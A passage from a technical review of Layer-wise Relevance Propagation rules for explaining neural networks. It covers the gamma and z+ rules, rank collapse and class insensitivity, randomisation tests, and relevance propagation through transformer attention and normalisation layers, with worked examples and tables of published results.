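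The experiments are more informative. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, computed two independent averages of the scores over noisy copies of each, and measured the distance between the two averages. A smaller distance means the average settles faster. Without rescaling, the distances for gradients were often hundreds or thousands of times as large as those for LRP, mostly because the scores differ in size. The table shows results after rescaling each average to length 1, with 100 noisy copies per average. Values above 1 mean LRP settled faster than gradient × input.

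| Network | z+ | LRP-gamma, γ = 1,000 | LRP-gamma, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny (a transformer) | 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

On the two convolutional networks, LRP-gamma was almost as good as the z+ rule. On the transformer it was worse than gradient × input, even at $\gamma = 1{,}000$, where one would expect it to be close to the z+ rule. The researchers did not check whether their condition held. In a transformer, the sum of a neuron's contributions can be strongly negative. If the negative contributions are about $1 + \gamma$ times as large as the positive ones, the denominator of the gamma rule is close to zero and the scores become very large. A few such neurons could distort an average, and Binder and colleagues saw signs of outliers at $\gamma = 100$. These values of $\gamma$ are also thousands of times larger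 than 0.04, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the rule behaves at the settings people normally use.

### LRP under attack in ordinary and Bayesian networks

*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) tested LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma at $\gamma = 0.1$ and the z+ rule under attack, which none of the measurements above did. Some attacks targeted the predicted class and others targeted the map directly. The researchers then counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels stayed the same.

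In ordinary networks, the maps often changed a lot even when the attack on the prediction failed. A prediction's robustness to the attack was also a poor guide to its map's robustness, and adversarial training did not solve the problem.

Bayesian networks produced considerably more stable maps. A Bayesian network is a collection of networks with different weights, each plausible given the training data. Its predictions and maps are averages over the collection. In one example, an attack on a handwritten digit did not change the predicted class in either an ordinary network or a Bayesian one with 100 members. Of the pixels that LRP-epsilon ranked in the top 30% before the attack, 46% remained there in the ordinary network and 68% in the Bayesian one, compared with the 30% expected if the maps were unrelated.

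Carbone and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging over a collection of networks. Training does not determine the gradient in directions along which real images never vary, so two networks that agree on all the data can have opposite gradients in those directions. If the collection gives both networks equal weight, these opposite gradients cancel in the average. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, unlimited data and no prior preference between the two networks.

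The improvement appeared with all three LRP rules on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer residual network, the improvement was modest. The researchers did not test ImageNet because training Bayesian networks of that size takes too much computation. They report how much the Bayesian networks improved on ordinary ones under each rule, so this does not show whether LRP-gamma withstands an attack better than LRP-epsilon on the same network.

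## Why favouring positive contributions can hide which class is explained

The z+ rule prevents amplification by passing relevance back only through positive contributions. But in a deep network, this can make the maps for "cat" and "dog" almost identical. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced this to a property of non-negative matrices.

### How the maps merge

With the z+ rule, each layer has a non-negative matrix in which each column holds the shares that one neuron passes down. The product of these matrices is the network's redistribution matrix, which has one column per class. Multiplying a class's column by its score gives the map for that class.

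If we add a layer on top of a network, the map for each new neuron is a weighted average of the maps for the neurons below it, because its shares are positive and sum to 1. An average lies between the things it averages, so the new maps cannot be further apart than the old ones and are usually closer together. The next layer averages them again.

As a small example, take two neurons in every layer and the same matrix each time:

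$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.96 |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) | 0.993 |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) | 0.9998 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two maps to 40% of its previous size, and both maps approach (⅔, ⅓). This merging is called rank collapse because a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank one. Once the maps have fully merged, choosing a different output can change only the scale of the map, and its sign if the output is negative. The scale is usually not visible in a heatmap because programs normalise the scores before drawing them.

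Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices stay bounded and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a non-zero entry in both. The conditions exclude the identity matrix, which passes each neuron's relevance to a single neuron below, so maps that start apart stay apart. The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Adding a layer never widens this angle, and under these conditions it shrinks to zero.

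Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became equal to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications. This overstates the speed for whole images, because the simulation treated every convolution as if its input were a single location.

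Dense layers connect every neuron to all neurons in the layer below, so any two columns are likely to overlap. Convolutions connect only neighbouring locations. With 1 × 1 kernels, relevance never leaves its location, so the columns for different locations are orthogonal and the collapse happens separately at each one. The collapse fixes how a location's relevance is divided among its channels, but not how much relevance the location gets. With 3 × 3 kernels, relevance spreads by one position per layer, so distant parts of the image mix slowly. The last convolutions of ResNet-50 use a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so three 3 × 3 layers can carry relevance from the centre to every other position. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image in this network.

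### Tests on three networks

The experiments used 200 validation images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers. The most direct experiment was a random-logit test, which compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the same network and image. The structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1 for the z+ rule and the other methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. In one VGG-16 example, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same.

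Another experiment repeated the layer randomisation of Adebayo and colleagues, replacing the trained weights with random ones from the top layer downwards. The maps that had failed the random-logit test also stayed nearly the same in this experiment, even after some convolutional layers had been randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a map, which is expected if the upper layers control only a single factor.

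To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and computed the cosine similarity of the results at the lower layers. A similarity of 1 means that the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the result. All the modified rules they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, even alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$, whose matrices contain negative entries. With $\alpha = 5$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. On the small network, the z+ rule reached a median similarity above 0.999999 after six layers.

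In convolutional layers, these figures apply to each location separately. A similarity of 0.99 therefore means the upper layers can hardly change the pattern within a location, but they may still determine which locations get the most relevance. The random-logit test is better evidence about complete maps.

DeepLIFT seems to avoid the collapse because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and propagated the two separately, DeepLIFT collapsed as well.

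### Composites keep some of the class information

A common remedy is a composite that uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutions. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, the maps from such composites changed, but mostly because whole areas became stronger or weaker, while the fine structure stayed the same. The dense layers determine where relevance enters the convolutional part, and the convergence begins below them. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composites did not prevent convergence across the image.

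Composites do better in a test with several objects. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A map that did not depend on the class would average 0.25 over the four classes. A composite with LRP-epsilon in the dense layers and the z+ rule in most convolutions did better than every other method they tested, including on ResNet-152.

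This result is compatible with the local collapse, since the test measures only which quarter of the image is relevant. The grids were also twice as wide as ordinary inputs, so relevance had to spread further before the quarters mixed. Rao and colleagues suspect that LRP benefited from a score that counts only positive relevance. They also tried $\gamma$ values from 0 to 0.25 and the z+ limit, and concluded that good localisation depends on the architecture and a careful choice of rules.

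### What carries over to LRP-gamma

Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-gamma, and the theorem does not cover it. At any finite $\gamma$, a neuron with negative contributions still passes back negative shares. The neuron's map is no longer an average of the maps below it and can lie outside their range, so the argument for rank collapse fails.

The limit does carry over. For a fixed network and image, LRP-gamma maps approach the z+ map as $\gamma$ grows, and they approach its class insensitivity too. Merging can start well before that. If a layer conserves relevance, each column of its matrix $R$ sums to 1, whether or not it has negative entries. Take two sets of relevance scores with the same total, one for each class. As they pass down through the layer, the sum of the absolute differences between them grows by a factor of at most

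$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{k,k'}\sum_j |R_{jk} - R_{jk'}|$$

For the z+ rule, $\tau$ is never above 1. For LRP-gamma it can be, but if it stays below some value smaller than 1 in every layer, the maps must merge despite the negative entries. For example, let one neuron receive contributions of 1 and −0.5 from two inputs, and let another receive 1 and 1:

| Rule | Shares of the first neuron | Shares of the second neuron | τ |
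|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | (1.67, −0.67) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.17 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (1.33, −0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.83 |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

In this layer, any $\gamma$ above 0.5 makes the two classes' maps more similar. A smaller $\gamma$ can make them differ more, but a larger difference does not guarantee informative maps. After ten such layers, LRP-0 ($\gamma = 0$) gives scores of about (114, −113) for one class and (57, −56) for the other. The scores differ greatly in size, but their pattern is nearly the same because large cancelling scores dominate both maps.

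Negative entries therefore don't guarantee class sensitivity, which fits the results for alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$. Sixt and colleagues also simulated random matrices in which negative entries had less weight than positive ones, and the columns still aligned when that weight was small enough. How much class sensitivity LRP-gamma loses depends on the network and on $\gamma$, so it has to be measured. Maeß and colleagues did this on VGG-16 and found that class sensitivity fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose, as expected, with no sharp threshold.

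### Objections to layer randomisation

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by several of LRP's developers, responds to the randomisation tests. It starts from the finding that two kinds of test rank explanation methods differently. In one test, the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were blurred. Blurring the regions chosen by LRP or guided backpropagation lowered the output much faster than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. Yet layer randomisation ranks those three gradient methods higher.

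One reason is that noise helps a method pass. The paper's result about rank correlation has a similar version for structural similarity, as long as the two maps cannot be negatively correlated, so noisy gradients have an advantage in this test too.

The other reason is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no weights above them can make that patch relevant. Skip connections preserve even more of the structure. In a 34-layer residual network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with their old values after one convolution near the top was randomised. The LRP map also hardly changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection.

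Large activations also tend to stay important when the weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. If the contribution of the large activations is positive, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most about 6%. The same regions of an image will therefore often dominate the map before and after randomisation.

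The paper illustrates this with LRP-gamma on VGG-16, using $\gamma = 1$ in the lowest convolutions and reducing it to 0.01 in the highest. With each of five sets of random weights in all layers above the twelfth, the maps still showed the same facial features and the outline of the same fish, and the lake stayed blank. LRP-gamma maps can partly survive randomisation even with a very small $\gamma$ near the output, although the paper gives no similarity score for this example.

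These arguments are convincing against using similarity scores to rank methods, though the paper itself accepts that randomisation is a valid yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all. They do less to defend the z+ rule. Noise can make two maps less alike, which explains why gradients do well in the test, but not why two z+ maps are practically identical. Preserved activations justify some similarity after randomisation, but this does not apply to the random-logit test, which leaves the whole network unchanged. Two classes may rely on many of the same features, but if one gets a much higher score, a map that looks the same for both does not show why.

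The occlusion results are not good evidence for the rule either. Guided backpropagation also did well in them, although its maps barely depend on the upper layers. As with pixel-flipping, a method can often score well just by finding the main object. Sixt and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs have only one, which they say partly explains why so few people had noticed the class insensitivity. They add that it may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

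### The alignment account

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer another explanation for the same behaviour in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that methods such as the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and RectGrad partly reconstruct the input image.

In a network with a single hidden layer, a ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weights point at least partly towards the input. The gradient sums the weights of the active neurons with positive or negative signs, so much of their common direction cancels. Removing the negative terms leaves a sum that points towards the input. Zheng and colleagues proved that with enough neurons and random weights that favour no direction, the resulting map approximates the image itself. Another theorem shows how alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below if the weight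 vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

This explains why a network with random weights can produce a recognisable picture. When Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rules to more layers of VGG-16, starting from the top, the maps became more similar to the image. The similarity was greater with random weights than with trained weights, which are further from meeting the theorems' conditions. The explanation also covers guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which do not multiply fixed non-negative matrices.

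Zheng and colleagues argue that rank collapse cannot be the right explanation, because if it were, no change to the upper layers would affect the map. They tested this by removing weights instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps lost much of their content, whereas randomising the weights had left it largely intact.

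The experiment rules out a complete collapse across the whole image, but the theory doesn't always predict one. The theorem doesn't cover layers with zero or orthogonal columns, and a layer with so few connections can easily have them. Sixt and colleagues also found that convolutions converge locally first, so upper layers can still cut off relevance to parts of the image. Rank collapse remains a good explanation for the z+ rule in dense layers and within single locations. The alignment account adds a reason why the common pattern looks like the image.

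Zheng and colleagues also question the role of large activations. They propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of activations in a layer, then from only the smallest 10% of positive activations. The two sets of maps differed when propagation started from a low layer, but not when it started near the top. Large activations are therefore not necessary for the effect, though they may still contribute to it.

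The theorems do not directly cover LRP-gamma, which reduces the influence of negative contributions without removing them. For the z+ rule, both accounts imply that a clear picture of the object is weak evidence that the map explains the chosen class.

### Understated evidence against a class

Favouring positive contributions distorts even a linear model. Suppose the score for "car" is 3 points for wheels minus 2 points for wings, which gives 1. Removing the wings would raise the score by 2, so the natural contributions are 3 for wheels and −2 for wings.

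| Rule | Wheels | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 |

All four maps sum to the correct total, so checking conservation will not reveal the problem. The problem matters most when the user wants to know the evidence against a class, for example why a classifier was unsure. Using a small $\gamma$ near the output avoids most of the distortion, because a neuron's positive and negative inputs are more likely to represent evidence for and against a class there.

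### Relevance for features that have no effect

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same maps. Gradients meet this requirement, but LRP-gamma does not, as the example with two ways of computing a maximum showed. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that when a network has more parameters than it needs, training may produce different weights for the same function, depending on how it started. The maps would then differ even though the predictions are the same.

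Another common requirement is that a feature with no effect on the function should get a score of zero. Rao and colleagues devised a rewrite that makes the z+ rule fail both requirements. A simple version starts with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and gives it three hidden ReLU neurons. One copies $x_1$ and the other two copy $x_2$. The output is

$$f = h_1 + 100\,h_2 - 100\,h_3$$

For non-negative inputs, the two copies of $x_2$ cancel exactly. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and the rules divide it as follows.

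| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| z+ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Even a small $\gamma$ assigns most of the relevance to a feature that has no effect on the function's output. Rao and colleagues showed the same problem in VGG-19 by adding a layer with two neurons that cancel each other out. The predictions stayed the same, but nearly all the z+ relevance moved to parts of the image that had no connection to the output.

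Training is unlikely to produce weights this large that cancel exactly. Milder cancellation is more plausible and has a smaller effect. If the weights were 1 and −1 instead of 100 and −100, $x_2$ would get 17% of the relevance at $\gamma = 0.25$. Different maps for two implementations may be justified if an explanation should describe a network's inner workings, but that justification doesn't help a user who wants to know which features affect the prediction.

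Sarpong and Commey warn that LRP can give relevance to a feature with no effect, but their overview also lists the standard LRP rules as implementation-invariant and as passing the randomisation test. LRP-0 is implementation-invariant in ReLU networks without biases, but LRP-gamma is not. The results for the z+ rule contradict the claim that the standard rules pass the randomisation test.

Networks that multiply signals can have a similar problem without any preference for positive contributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) uses the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with an output of 24 and a rule that splits relevance equally at each multiplication. The scores are (6, 6, 12) if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but (12, 6, 6) if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. Setting any input to zero would lower the output by 24.

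### Subtracting the map for the other classes

If two maps share a large common pattern, subtracting one from the other should reveal what is specific to each class. Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, computes one z+ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together. It scales each map to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive values.

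In the 2 × 2 example, subtracting the map for class B from the map for class A after five layers leaves (0.01, −0.01). This correctly shows that the first feature favours class A, but the difference is only 1% of the relevance, and a heatmap normalised to full brightness would hide how small it is. After 18 layers, the difference would be smaller than one part in ten million, which is about the limit of precision of the 32-bit numbers that most networks use. Subtraction can therefore reveal a small class-specific difference but not restore one that has disappeared. It should work better with a composite or a moderate $\gamma$, which preserve more of the difference.

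Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation changes the last dense layer. It takes the z+ shares of the chosen class and subtracts the shares computed with every weight's sign reversed. This introduces negative relevance at the top and makes the maps more sensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues point out that the layers below still use the z+ rule, so with more dense layers underneath, the maps would become insensitive to the class again.

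### Splitting the network into two monotone parts

A more elaborate proposal keeps negative evidence in a separate stream. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights, $f = g - h$. Both parts are monotone, which means that raising one of their inputs can never lower their output. The rewrite relies on the identity

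$$\max(0, a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

where $a$ collects a neuron's positive contributions and $b$ the size of its negative ones. For a neuron with contributions of 1 and −0.9, the two streams carry 1 and 0.9, and their difference is the usual activation of 0.1. If the negative contribution grows and the neuron switches off, both streams carry the same value. The network still gives the same predictions, but a backward pass can now use information that the ReLU would have discarded.

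SplitLRP applies LRP-epsilon to this double network. Since no weights are negative, nothing can cancel, and the rule needs no $\gamma$. Zimmermann and Loho compared it with LRP-gamma on 566 photographs. The pointing-game score below is the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object. The pixel-flipping score measures how far the output falls while the top 20% of pixels are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures.

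| Method | VGG-16, pointing game | VGG-16, pixel-flipping | ResNet-18, pointing game | ResNet-18, pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.87 | 1.47 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.92 | 0.85 | 1.74 |
| SplitCAM | 0.84 | 2.40 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Random scores | 0.46 | 1.59 | 0.44 | 1.07 |

SplitLRP found the object more often than LRP-gamma on VGG-16, and its maps changed less under small input changes. But its pixel-flipping scores were worse than those of random maps on both networks. The VGG-16 comparison is also uneven because the SplitLRP maps come from a late layer, while the LRP-gamma maps in the table come from the input.

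There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that SplitLRP restores class sensitivity. With non-negative weights and activations, its backward pass multiplies non-negative matrices, as the z+ rule does. If their product collapses to rank one, both streams have the same pattern for every class, and subtracting one from the other gives that same pattern.

SplitCAM multiplies activations by adjusted gradients from the split network, so this objection does not apply to it in the same way. Its pixel-flipping scores were far better than SplitLRP's, though slightly below those of LayerCAM, the existing method it extends (2.47 on VGG-16 and 1.43 on ResNet-18). These scores do not measure how the maps for two classes differ on the same image, so a random-logit test would be needed to tell whether splitting the network solves the problem.

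## Propagation rules for transformers and language models

The gamma rule changes how relevance passes through weighted sums. Transformers, the networks used in current language models and many image classifiers, also multiply activations by each other and divide them by a measure of their overall size. Both operations distort gradient-based maps, and no value of $\gamma$ can fix this.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or image patches, and represents each as a list of numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks (small networks also called MLPs) process each token separately. Skip connections add each block's output to a running total called the residual stream.

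Leaving out a linear layer that follows, attention computes the output for token $j$ as a weighted average of the token representations $x_i$:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{q_{i'j}}}$$

The matching score $q_{ij}$ depends on both tokens, and the softmax on the right turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Normalisation layers keep activations at a similar size throughout the network. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama language models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

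### Relevance lost in normalisation and attention

Suppose an RMSNorm layer receives the activations (1, 7). The mean of their squares is 25, so the layer divides them by $\sqrt{25} = 5$ and outputs $(y_1, y_2) = (0.2, 1.4)$. If the network's output is $3y_1 + y_2$, it equals 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.

| Method | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
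| Divisor treated as a constant | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |

Gradient × input scores always sum to the rate at which the output grows when all inputs grow by the same factor. Here they sum to zero, because doubling both activations would also double the divisor and leave the output at 2. The second activation contributes 1.4 to the output but gets a negative score, because raising it would also raise the divisor.

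Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. If $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the total relevance gets through. As the example shows, the individual scores need not be small, so the heatmap may still look normal.

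Attention breaks conservation differently, by multiplying the weights $p_{ij}$ by the representations $x_i$, both of which depend on the input. Gradient × input scores can then sum to more than the output, as they did for the product $x_1x_2$. Ali and colleagues assumed that the matching scores and representations average zero under the attention weights. Under this assumption, the conservation error is twice the covariance between the two, multiplied by the gradient from the layer above. This covariance is rarely zero because the matching scores are computed from the representations, so some attention layers get too much relevance and others too little.

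The repair is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear, and LRP can divide relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

In PyTorch, this takes one `detach` command in each attention and normalisation layer, followed by ordinary gradient × input. The predictions don't change. On short film reviews, an explanation took 12 milliseconds instead of 17, because there was less to differentiate.

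Ali and colleagues tested each part of the repair separately. They started with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real words from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for three of their nine datasets. Higher values are better.

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
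|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Constant normalisation divisor | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. The linear layers still used the equivalent of LRP-0, so none of the improvement came from favouring positive contributions.

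### AttnLRP

If the attention weights are constants, no relevance reaches the matching scores, and the explanation cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore propagate relevance through the weights as well. When two activations multiply, each gets half of the relevance. The half that goes to the attention weights then passes through the softmax by the rule

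$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input of the softmax, $s_i$ is the corresponding output and $R'_i$ is the relevance of that output. This is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone.

The rule does not conserve relevance. For inputs of (1, 0), the softmax outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 0.27 and the second receives none, so 0.73 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by comparing it to a bias, because a softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ for each even if all its inputs are zero.

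Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can make relevance scores extremely large. In one question-answering example, two earlier rules that do this produced scores of up to $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The earlier rules can give relevance to an input that is zero, and the next layer down then divides by that zero.

The softmax rule can still produce large cancelling scores. Adding 10 to both inputs in the example leaves the softmax outputs unchanged but changes the inputs' scores to 2.96 and −2.69. The equal split of products, meanwhile, violates implementation invariance, as the three-factor example from *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* showed.

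### Gamma for images, epsilon for text

AttnLRP uses the gamma rule only in vision transformers, in the convolutions and the linear layers of the feed-forward blocks. In language models it uses LRP-epsilon throughout. Achtibat and colleagues chose these rules after looking at the attribution maps. The maps for vision transformers were noisy, which they attribute to shattered gradients, whereas those for language models were sparse and had no visible noise. They suggest the reason may be that text is discrete, but did not test this.

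Many activations and neuron outputs in a transformer are negative, so the gamma rule is applied in the version that favours contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. This version also prevents the denominator from passing through zero, a problem that may explain what went wrong when Binder and colleagues applied LRP-gamma to a vision transformer.

The results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet separate the effect of gamma from that of the attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They measured faithfulness as the area between the two resulting curves of model output.

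| Attention rule | Rule in linear layers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Constant weights | LRP-epsilon | 2.53 |
| Constant weights | LRP-gamma | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | LRP-gamma | 6.19 |

Switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule more than doubled the score, while AttnLRP's attention rules added only 0.13. Integrated Gradients scored 1.54, and SmoothGrad scored −0.04, which is no better than random scores.

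This is the most direct evidence that the gamma rule helps in transformers, although it comes from the researchers who proposed using the rule there. They warn that $\gamma$ has to be tuned for each model and dataset. Like other pixel-flipping tests on ImageNet, this one provides little evidence about class sensitivity.

AttnLRP's attention rules made a larger difference on language models, where the gamma rule was not used. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, faithfulness on film reviews was 2.50 with AttnLRP, 1.72 with constant attention weights and 0.12 with gradient × input. For questions about a text, the researchers checked how often the highest-scoring token lay in the correct answer. For Mixtral 8x7b, which uses additional softmax layers to route tokens to specialised sub-networks, the figure was 96% with AttnLRP and 50% with constant weights. For Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard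 attention, the figures were 94% and 91%.

Gradient × input does badly on language models, even though LRP-epsilon maps of the same models look clean. Much of the noise probably comes from the attention and normalisation layers, not the linear layers that the gamma rule would change.

### Finding the subject of a verb

AttnLRP is not the best choice for every language model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

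Besides the gradient methods and AttnLRP, they tested ALTI-Logit and a version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants. ALTI-Logit also treats them as constants but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. Both LRP variants used the epsilon rule in linear layers.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
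| ALTI-Logit | not run | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models but third on GPT-2, behind both methods that treat attention weights as constant. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the architectures share most of their components. Gradient magnitude matched AttnLRP on BERT-base but was hardly better than chance on Llama. A method that works on one family of language models may therefore fail on another.

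The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form relies mainly on the subject. A stricter version also required every other token to have a score of zero or below. All three decomposition methods did worse than random scores on that version. Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign of a score is not a good guide to whether a word belongs to the subject.

All of these rules may also leave out some relevance. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the input.

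### Image models that change resolution

Newer vision transformers restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring patches or replace the softmax with something that needs less computation. AttnLRP has no rules for some of these operations, and software that uses gradients for them instead can lose all the relevance at a normalisation layer.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. For example, merging four patches means joining their representations and applying a linear layer, so the rule for linear maps covers it. In attention, HiLRP treats the attention weights as constants. In an ablation, this retained 82% of the relevance, compared with 29% for AttnLRP's softmax rule.

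The table compares HiLRP with an extension of AttnLRP that uses plain gradients wherever a rule is missing. The pointing score is the share of 100 images whose highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The relevance sum is given as a fraction of the output, so 1 would be exact conservation.

| Network | Extended AttnLRP, pointing | Extended AttnLRP, relevance sum | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, relevance sum |
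|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Maps whose scores sum to zero still located the object in 80% to 93% of images, so a localisation test would not reveal the failure. HiLRP avoids losing all the relevance, but 23% to 87% of it is still missing at the pixels. The researchers claim exact conservation only for the operations between tokens, and attribute the remaining loss to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions.

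HiLRP sets $\gamma$ to 0.25 in most layers and 0.05 in the convolutions of EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between noise and sign balance, since a larger $\gamma$ gives cleaner maps but favours positive evidence. On EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance also grows sharply as $\gamma$ approaches zero. The researchers' theory does not determine the right $\gamma$, although localisation depends on it in every network they tested.

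Their formula strengthens positive weights, not positive contributions, so it has the problem with negative activations that AttnLRP's version avoids.

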